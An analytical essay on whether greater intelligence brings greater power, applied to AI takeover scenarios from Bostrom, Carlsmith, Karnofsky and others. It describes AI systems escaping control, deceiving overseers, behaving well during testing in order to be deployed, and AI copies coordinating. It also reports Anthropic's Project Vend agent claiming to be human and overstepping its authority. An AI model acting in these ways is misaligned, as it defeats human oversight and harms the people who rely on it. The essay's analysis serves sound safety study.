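Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a company that develops AI systems, so he has an interest in how useful they turn out to be. In 2024, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force. Hiring more of them doesn't help much if there are no planes left to fly. He lists five things that could run short in the same way:

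- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments hold back inventions that work, such as supersonic airliners.
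- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Waiting for experiments can limit how much faster thinking speeds up research. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. If the scientists could think a hundred times faster, the drug would still take just over six years. To finish much sooner, they would have to use their intelligence to reduce the number of experiments needed or to run several at once.

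Amodei rejects both the idea that intelligence far beyond ours would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. But the AI he has in mind also has ample resources, since it consists of millions of copies that can use the internet, order materials and direct laboratory work. If it achieved as much as he hopes, that would not be evidence that intelligence is sufficient for power, because *K* would have been large from the start.

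### Headroom and prediction

*Headroom* is how far performance on a task could improve beyond the best human level. Noughts and crosses has none, since any careful player can already avoid losing. Grace suggests that forks have very little. If today's forks are 95 per cent as good as a fork can be, even a perfect designer could improve them by only about 5 per cent. She expects more headroom where people use poor methods. Before calculators existed, for example, someone might have guessed that a machine would easily beat us at arithmetic, because we can hold only a few digits in our heads. When Grace thinks about whole economies, she seems to be using her intuitions about water, and she suspects that much human thinking makes do with intuitions borrowed from other subjects.

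Performance in a contest can be close to its physical limit and still leave room to win. Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* points out that no brain could hit a baseball that passes out of reach. But a batter can miss some balls and still help the team score more runs than its opponents. Grace adds that if both sides improve, neither gains. If brilliant prosecutors faced brilliant defence lawyers, for example, the verdicts might be much the same as before.

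#### Chaos and missing data

Intelligence doesn't help anyone guess how a fair coin will land. Chaotic systems such as the weather are more predictable, but small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand, so measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only ten days, and measurements a million times more accurate by only twenty.

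Neil Lawrence, who works on machine learning, argues that such limits on prediction also limit intelligent decisions. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts these limits but replies that humans may be nowhere near them. His best evidence comes from a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a certain date. The best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. They also beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

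So it was possible to forecast better than most people, and even better than professionals. It is less clear how much of the superforecasters' lead came from intelligence, since they also had good techniques and took great care, and forecasters did better in teams. Sotala thinks a machine could forecast better still, because people can usually keep only about three causes in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop.

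Over longer periods the lead may disappear. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, think the task is impossible, and ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

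This counts against plans that rely on a long chain of unlikely events. Nintil discusses a scenario in which an AI system throws cupcakes at a puppy and starts a civil war in Brazil through a series of accidents. Nintil doubts that anyone could model the world accurately enough to do that on purpose. But an agent that can't foresee a crisis may still respond to it better than its rivals. Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner argue that forecasters may have had no chance of predicting the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that good ones could have predicted much of what followed.

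### From 45 to 48 per cent

In the LessWrong post *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, Sigmund Porell objects that greater intelligence may add little power when outcomes are hard to predict. If nobody has enough information to tell how a decision will turn out, an agent vastly more intelligent than a human might only choose an action with a 48 per cent chance of success instead of one with a 45 per cent chance. Porell suspects that most important decisions are like this.

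The natural reply is that small advantages add up. The essayist Gwern, whom Nintil quotes, notes that a runner needs to be only a fraction of a second faster to win, and that an investor who beats the market by 1 per cent a year can make a fortune. An agent with a 55 per cent chance of winning each of 101 independent contests has about an 84 per cent chance of winning most of them. Even with Porell's own figures, raising the chance of winning each contest from 45 to 48 per cent raises the chance of winning most of the 101 from about 16 to about 34 per cent.

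But many contests are not independent. Suppose a company opens 101 shops, each with a 75 per cent chance of making a profit in a good economy and a 35 per cent chance in a bad one. If good and bad economies are equally likely, each shop's overall chance is 55 per cent. Yet the chance that most of the shops make a profit is only about 50 per cent, and opening more wouldn't raise it, because whether most of them make a profit depends almost entirely on the economy.

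Rivals also learn, which can erode an agent's advantage. If an agent has a 55 per cent chance of winning each of the first 11 contests, but its opponents then copy its methods and make the other 90 even, its chance of winning most of the 101 falls from 84 to about 54 per cent.

Some contests can't be repeated. A general whose coup fails will probably not get a second attempt. Raising the chance of success from 45 to 48 per cent would mean only three more successes for every hundred such generals. Other plans need every step to work. If a plot has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole plot has a 35 per cent chance. Raising each step to 95 per cent raises the total to 60 per cent, which is a large gain, but the plot would still have a two-in-five chance of failing.

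Porell's example is therefore strongest for rare, decisive gambles and weakest for trading, hiring or looking for flaws in software, where an agent can try repeatedly and no single failure does much damage.

### Charlotte and David

Even an agent that wins most of its contests may start far behind. Grace says that people who expect greater intelligence to win in the long run may be relying on two separate claims, which she explains with two imaginary agents:

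1. If Charlotte has more control than David now, she will tend to have an even larger share of it later.
2. If Charlotte is more intelligent than David, she will have a larger share later even if David has more of everything else now.

Grace finds both claims questionable. They also conflict when David is ahead but Charlotte is cleverer, since the first favours David and the second Charlotte. Anyone who predicts that a clever newcomer will take over needs the second claim to explain how it gets ahead, and perhaps the first to explain why nobody then catches up.

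The first claim doesn't follow just from the fact that power helps people get more power. If Charlotte has £60 million and David has £40 million, and both double their money, the gap grows from £20 million to £40 million, but her share of the total is still 60 per cent. Her share rises only if her money grows faster than his. She might manage that by buying his suppliers or getting a law changed. But several weaker rivals can also join forces against the strongest one.

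#### Catching up by growing

The formula for power gives the second claim some support even when intelligence and resources are complements. Suppose again that *r* is −1. Charlotte has an intelligence of 100 and resources of 1, so her power is 1.98. David has an intelligence of 10 and resources of 100, so his power is about 18. If each of them adds a tenth of their power to their resources every year, Charlotte's power overtakes David's in the fourteenth year, when she still has less than a tenth of his resources.

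Her power at any moment can't be more than twice her resources, but that limit rises as she gains more. She is short of resources, so each extra unit adds a lot to her power. David is short of intelligence, and in this example he can't get any more.

In reality he could hire clever people or buy an AI system, and then he might never lose his lead. Charlotte also needs to keep what she earns. If somebody else takes all of it, her power stays at 1.98, however intelligent she is. Whether an AI agent could own anything is partly a legal question, covered later.

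#### Catching up by fighting

David may interfere with Charlotte's growth. Suppose they compete for a fixed stock of 100 coins, and Charlotte wins 55 per cent of rounds. The loser of each round gives the winner one coin, and they play until one of them has all 100.

| Charlotte's starting coins | Coins per round | Chance that she ends up with all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18% |
| 10 | 1 | 87% |
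| 10 | As many as the poorer player has | 14% |

With ten coins, Charlotte can survive some early bad luck and then usually win through skill, but with one coin she will probably lose everything before her skill can make a difference. Intelligence can thus overcome a large deficit in resources, but only with some resources in reserve.

In the last row, the players and their skill are the same, but David sets the stakes. He makes every round as large as the poorer player can afford, so Charlotte gets few chances to use her advantage, and a single early loss leaves her with nothing. The richer but less clever side should therefore want a quick, decisive fight, while the cleverer but poorer side should want a long series of small contests, preferably ones the richer side doesn't notice.

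### Changing which resources matter

All these calculations assume a fixed list of useful resources, but intelligence can change the list. Kording is right that hands limit how fast someone can restack books, but a clever person might fetch a trolley, or notice that nobody needs the books moved. Before people knew that cowpox protected against smallpox, a cow with cowpox was no use against the disease. Understanding the connection made such a cow a resource for the farmer Benjamin Jesty, who used one to protect his family.

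Amodei expects bottlenecks to limit what intelligence can do at first, but he expects it to get round them increasingly over time, although physical laws will always remain. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals, or design instruments to collect the missing data. One of his examples is the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which uses part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about this part since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that such discoveries needed only someone to make the connection, and that many more talented researchers might make them ten or more times as fast.

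Looking only at successes can lead us to overestimate how far intelligence can replace other resources, because nobody lists the clever ideas from the 1980s that would have wasted 25 years of work. Amodei also points out that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill, but a scientist who has made one usually gets a better laboratory, which may help with the next.

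Sotala similarly argues that how predictable something is depends partly on who is trying to predict it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until scientists developed modern meteorology, and computers can now use people's Facebook "likes" to describe their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends can. A more able agent might find useful patterns where we see only noise. But meteorologists also needed weather stations, and the personality descriptions required data from Facebook users, so better methods made other resources more valuable instead of replacing them.

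The formula can't represent this kind of change, because *K* is a single number that someone has to add up in advance. An agent that finds a use for something everyone else throws away raises its *K* without being given anything. How long it keeps the advantage depends on whether others can see what it did and have the means to copy it. Jesty's neighbours needed only an infected cow to copy him, but few people could copy a chip factory after touring it.

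## What follows for advanced AI agents

Bostrom's account of how an AI system could take control of the world depends on much more than the claim that intelligence helps. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter of his book, lists six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to a system trying to do this. The last column of the table, which isn't Bostrom's, suggests what each superpower would need besides skill.

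| Superpower | What the system would use it for | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Computing power |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Information about opponents |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, escaping human control | People who will listen |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, escaping control | A network connection and flawed software |
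| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance, space transport | Laboratories and materials |
| Economic productivity | Making money | Customers and somewhere to keep the money |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of the world combined. A program that finds more software flaws than any human engineer doesn't qualify if all the world's engineers, using their own programs, together find more. A system with all six superpowers would almost certainly get its way, so the main uncertainty is how it would acquire them.

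Bostrom answers that one skill can produce others. A system that was very good at AI research, for instance, could build the social skills it lacked. In his scenario, researchers make a system that helps to improve itself and gradually becomes the main cause of its own improvement. It then plans in secret while pretending to cooperate, and acts openly only when it is ready. The scenario requires intelligence to be both a sufficient and a dominant source of power, because the system starts with little besides the computers its developers run it on and ends up stronger than governments that have armies.

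Like Grace and Carlsmith, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to be to us what a man is to a mouse, and Davis asks what would happen if it were more like what an elephant is to a mouse.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom for using three different conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to do most mental tasks that humans can do and a quantity measurable on a single scale. A system could have that ability without having a definite place on the scale.

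### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith avoids some of these problems by rarely using the word "intelligence". His argument concerns AI systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans to reach its objectives and carries them out, using a model of the world.
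- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to predict, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

The Go program AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only the Go board. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request counts as a planner only if it also uses plans to choose its own actions.

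When Carlsmith calls a system "more intelligent", he means it is better at things like planning, learning and communicating. He explicitly doesn't mean that it is better at achieving its objectives, so his argument doesn't make intelligent systems powerful by definition. But his first condition does refer to power, because it picks out tasks that bring power. He admits that the condition is imprecise, and that the list of such tasks can change a great deal as society does. He also deliberately set a low standard, so some systems that meet all three conditions might not be very threatening. He knows of no good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

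The argument itself has six steps:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build such systems at a cost they can afford.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause great damage, together more than a trillion dollars' worth.
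5. This will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of all six steps at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. His original figure for the first step was about 65 per cent, which implies a combined chance of roughly 8 per cent for the other five.

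The relation between intelligence and power matters most in the fifth step. Bostrom's system has to win from a weak position, whereas the systems in Carlsmith's argument may already be running factories, managing money and advising governments because people wanted them to. It would therefore be enough for Carlsmith's argument if intelligence were a separable source of power and people kept giving resources to the systems that use them best. Intelligence wouldn't have to be a sufficient source, or strictly even a dominant one, since by then the systems might also have most of the resources. One system wouldn't have to defeat all the others either, because, as Carlsmith points out, chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world.

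He stresses that trying to gain power is very different from succeeding. Success depends on how capable the system is and on what opposes it, which will probably include other AI systems that people use for defence. A system that could break into any bank today might fail against the banks of ten years from now.

### Outthinking everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently intelligent AI could overcome its lack of money, allies and a body. An article from AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, makes a similar case about intelligence in the broad sense. According to the article, nobody can predict the moves the chess champion Magnus Carlsen will use to beat them, but they can predict that he will play better than they do. Likewise, people might be unable to say how a superintelligence would defeat them and still have good reason to think it would.

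According to the article, this reasoning works only where there are so many possible strategies that a better player can find surprising ones. It wouldn't work for noughts and crosses. The world is certainly complicated enough, but it differs from chess, where players start with equal forces. Carlsen could probably beat a beginner without his queen. He would lose to a good club player with a full set of pieces if he had only a king and a few pawns. With only a king he couldn't beat anyone, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Carlsen's skill is a separable source of success at chess but not a sufficient one, and whether it is dominant depends on how many pieces he has to give up.

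Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a king in chess can't hire the other side's bishops, whereas an agent in the real world can earn money and recruit people. AISafety.info gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of the digital currency Bitcoin, who made billions anonymously and never needed to be human. This shows that a person can get extremely rich without showing their face or having a famous name or an office. But Nakamoto's coins became valuable only because many strangers decided to accept them, and nobody can tell from one success how many equally clever people invented currencies that no one wanted.

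An agent that starts with almost nothing also needs time. As the earlier coin game showed, skill overcomes scarce resources most reliably through many small contests, but a richer opponent who notices early enough can force a large one. So the case for intelligence as a dominant source of power is strongest if the agent can gather resources for a long time before anyone objects.

### Outnumbering everyone

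Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. He leaves aside whether they would want to, and supposes that they all work together against us and that each can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer.

His argument relies on the difference between how much computing power it takes to train an AI system and how much it takes to run it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same amount of computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times as many workers as Google has, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more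 copies on the computers they had.

Copies also don't need to sleep. Someone with a full-time job works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 300 million copies working day and night would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion people. They might think faster too. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's comparison that a computer chip's clock ticks about ten million times as fast as a brain cell can fire. This doesn't mean the chip would think ten million times as fast, since one thought may take it many more ticks. But greater speed would help with work that can't be divided among copies, such as a proof in which each line depends on the one before.

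Grace's objection that an agent can't match a society unless it works on the scale of one has less force here. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a similar objection in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page on their book's website. They say a small civilisation of AI minds exists as soon as a company starts enough copies of a new model to meet demand. A population of copies can grow as much in minutes as a human population does in centuries. If a million copies of some system could take over, they expect people to be running a million copies soon after building it.

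#### Switching the copies off

Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AI systems by unplugging the servers, but he doesn't find this very comforting. The copies might persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or appear to be working for a company while doing something else. He thinks a modest amount of property that nobody could shut down would be enough to begin with.

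At this point his argument starts to resemble Bostrom's. Until then, the copies get their power from computers that somebody else owns and lets them use. To keep that power against the owner's wishes, they have to turn ability into resources without the owner's help, so intelligence has to be nearly sufficient for power. The experiments on persuasion showed that AI systems can change strangers' opinions for a while, but persuading someone to hide a data centre from the police is much harder.

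#### Whether the copies would act together

Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI systems, which will keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this wouldn't help if the systems sided with each other against humans, because their total number and what they control would then matter. That is right, but it assumes that the systems would cooperate. Hundreds of millions of human workers could bring down almost any government if they all acted together, but they hardly ever do. Copies of one system may be more alike than people are, which could make it easier for them to agree. But one copy may work for a bank and another for its rival, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's fleets of AI agents don't all work in harmony.

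Grace would ask how much thinking the systems do in total, and how much of it serves their own ends. If all the world's AI systems together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. If 300 million copies of an AI system spent a thousandth of their effort on their own aims and the rest on the jobs people gave them, they would put the equivalent of 300,000 full-time copies into those aims. That is more than Google's whole workforce, but far less than the effort available to the people and AI systems that might oppose them.

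### Automated firms

Patel thinks power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, so he doubts that one AI will outthink everyone else. He instead expects automated firms to outcompete other firms "in normal capitalist ways".

For instance, a company staffed almost entirely by AI systems might offer to manage a town's water supply for 10 per cent less than anyone else. The council would have good reason to accept, and the company would already have a bank account, a legal identity and a contract. Its systems wouldn't need to be brilliant or deceive anybody. Patel's prediction therefore requires only that intelligence be a separable source of power, and it could come true slowly. A firm with 1 per cent of a market of fixed size, whose sales grew by 50 per cent a year, would take nearly ten years to win half of it. People would have time to respond, but there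 might never be a specific point at which they had to.

It is less clear who would hold the power. Grace points out that AI systems presumably don't need wages to work, so the money they earn will probably go to their owners. The systems would gain little apart from whatever influence they could slip into their work. A system that writes advertisements, for example, might word them in ways that also served its own aims. At first, automated firms would mostly make their shareholders more powerful. The AI systems would gain power as the shareholders stopped checking what the firm did, or could no longer understand it.

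A reader of Patel's essay objected that he drew the wrong contrast, because one AI is already a collective. It can copy itself and pass on its memories, and AI systems can communicate more easily with one another than with people. Another reader argued that among humans, the physicist's understanding and the politician's feel for people usually belong to different people, so someone has to bring them together. An AI system could have both, and thousands of nearly identical copies could use them for a shared purpose.

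These replies explain how an AI collective might avoid the quarrels and misunderstandings that slow down human organisations. They don't fully answer Patel, though, because he means collaboration with other people. A million copies that agreed perfectly among themselves would still have no votes, and they would still need soldiers to obey their orders.

Grace raises a more general doubt that the arguments for expecting AI takeover would apply equally well to corporations. Corporations seek power, pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end human control of the world. Carlsmith answers that human abilities limit what corporations can do and human values guide them. Patel's automated firms would gradually lose both restraints as AI systems replaced their staff.

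### What people can refuse

An AI agent's power will depend on the *affordances* people choose to give it, which are the things its situation lets it do, such as hold money, use a network or sign a contract. Bob, the average American in Grace's comparison, likewise owes most of his power to society. Grace imagines a world full of capable AI systems that can't own property or vote, don't get paid and face suspicion almost everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly confident that people can stop capability from turning into power.

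People also have a reason to refuse, because they can't yet check an AI agent's goals. Grace thinks this puts AI agents at a serious disadvantage when they compete for jobs. They will be competing with humans who have the latest AI tools. An AI agent might react faster than a person who has to keep consulting a program. But for a large decision that takes months, such as where to build a reservoir, the few minutes the person spends using the program hardly matter. An employer could then get nearly the same quality of work from someone she trusts more.

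In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader thought that if a trading program began to acquire a large share of the world's wealth, it would give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that before allowing this, governments would close the stock markets for good and make anyone buying shares sign on paper in person. Governments could cancel financial wealth this way, but closing the markets would be enormously expensive, so they might put it off until the program's owners had bought things that are harder to cancel, such as land and factories.

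#### Reasons to say yes

The main objection to relying on refusal is that people will often want to grant the access. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they solve problems in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, plan political campaigns and invent clean sources of energy. They don't care about helping humans, and in some circumstances they would take power for themselves. When a pandemic began, people would feel strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine. Candidates who refused their advice would lose elections to candidates who accepted it. The chimpanzees would gradually gain influence outside the laboratory, through steps that each seemed sensible to the people taking them.

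Whoever grants an AI agent a dangerous kind of access gets most of the benefit, while everybody shares the risk. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions. The risk also grows with the number of organisations making the decision. If 30 organisations each had a 97 per cent chance of refusing, there would be a 60 per cent chance that at least one agreed. This assumes they decide independently, which they wouldn't if one law bound them all. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also compete to be first, yet they don't seem to race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation and the threat of lawsuits.

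Governments have few such restraints when they compete with one another. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that countries falling behind rivals might be tempted to let AI systems make decisions about nuclear weapons. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. They also report the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. Somebody can refuse at each of those stages, but governments in an arms race may try to remove as many of the stages as they can.

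People might also grant AI systems affordances because they think it is right. Grace imagines persuasive AI systems that tempt people to hand them power by claiming to be an oppressed minority. Carlsmith expects such systems to have a reason to make these appeals whether or not they are justified, and he thinks at least some of the appeals will be justified.

A laboratory that catches an AI system early, while it is trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, can shut it down, but removing it could be very difficult once it has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would detect, so they may cause fewer visible incidents, which people may wrongly take as a sign that the systems' goals have improved.

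### An AI shopkeeper

In a small experiment by Anthropic, an AI agent tried to turn skill into real-world results. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office run by a version of Claude named Claudius. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, which supplied the equipment. According to the original instructions quoted in a blog post about the project, Claudius was told that it owned the vending machine, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could set prices, search the web and talk to customers on the office messaging system.

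Claudius lost money in the first phase. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius software to keep track of customers, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a record of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

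Claudius's improvement looks like evidence that a more intelligent agent does better, but Anthropic changed the model and the tools at about the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing it for discounts. It would have been a fairer test to run the old model with the new tools.

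#### Colleagues with the same weaknesses

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of Cash. It says the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. By contrast, an agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise succeeded, partly because it had a separate job.

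Many copies of one AI system may all make the same mistakes, which is a problem for the idea that they amount to a civilisation. If a thousand people independently consider a bad plan and each has a 1 per cent chance of spotting the flaw, somebody almost certainly will, but a thousand copies that think alike may all miss it. Copying therefore increases the amount of work a system can do more than it improves the system's judgement, unless the copies have different roles, information or training.

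#### Who gained power over whom

Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a human before each purchase. But it sometimes acted as though it had more authority than it did. After someone reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until another employee pointed out that it wasn't allowed to employ anyone. It was also ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until somebody explained that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

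On the whole, people gained more power over Claudius than it gained over them. During a vote on the new manager's name, one employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for one name. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the real chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control. Anthropic also invited Wall Street Journal reporters to test the system, and they found ways to get things for free.

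Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius's weakness came partly from its motives, and a developer could train a more hard-headed shopkeeper without making it more intelligent. Both phases used models from 2025, so their gullibility is poor evidence of how gullible later models are.

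Claudius was also easy to overrule because very little depended on it. If a hospital relied on a similar agent to order all its medicines, its managers might hesitate to switch it off, even after a mistake much worse than the onions. An agent can become more powerful as people come to depend on it, without becoming cleverer or gaining new permissions.

### Test scores, access held and access within reach

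What to measure when deciding whether an AI agent is safe to use depends on which of these accounts of power is correct. Test scores are one option, since they are fairly easy to collect and allow systems to be compared. If Carlsmith is right, the tests should concentrate on tasks that bring power, such as persuasion and strategy, instead of averaging over all tasks. But he also warns that a strategically aware system might behave well during testing in order to be deployed. Rendall and colleagues add that current assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate.

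The person deciding could instead list the accounts the agent can use, the machines it controls and the people who follow its instructions. This often gives a very different answer. A system that writes brilliant mathematical proofs on a sealed computer has almost no access, while a simple payroll program may move millions of pounds every month. The list is easy to check and covers most of what Grace and Patel think power consists of. But it describes only the agent's current access, so two agents with identical permissions would look equally safe even if one could easily talk its way into more.

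The question closest to Wyeth's idea of intelligence is what access the agent could gain. Testers could put the agent in a controlled setting, withhold something such as the authority to make payments, and see whether the agent gets it anyway. The result would depend as much on the people and safeguards around the agent as on the agent itself, since Claudius might have found it easier to hire a security officer in an office where nobody knew the rules. Testers would therefore have to repeat the exercise with different people and safeguards.

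A long run of failures is weaker evidence than it seems that an agent can't succeed. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success at each attempt would still fail 50 times in a row about 8 per cent of the time. Even a much smaller chance matters if there are many copies of the agent. If each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of working, a million copies making one attempt each would produce about 100 successes on average. In practice people would probably respond after the first success they noticed, so the total would depend heavily on how soon they noticed it.

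The access an agent can gain can also change while the agent stays the same. Carlsmith expects automated factories, vehicles and weapons to be much easier for AI systems to control than ones that need human workers. An agent that could gain little from a town whose engineers open the valves by hand might gain a great deal once the town connected the valves to the internet. The people responsible would therefore need to retest the agent whenever its surroundings changed.
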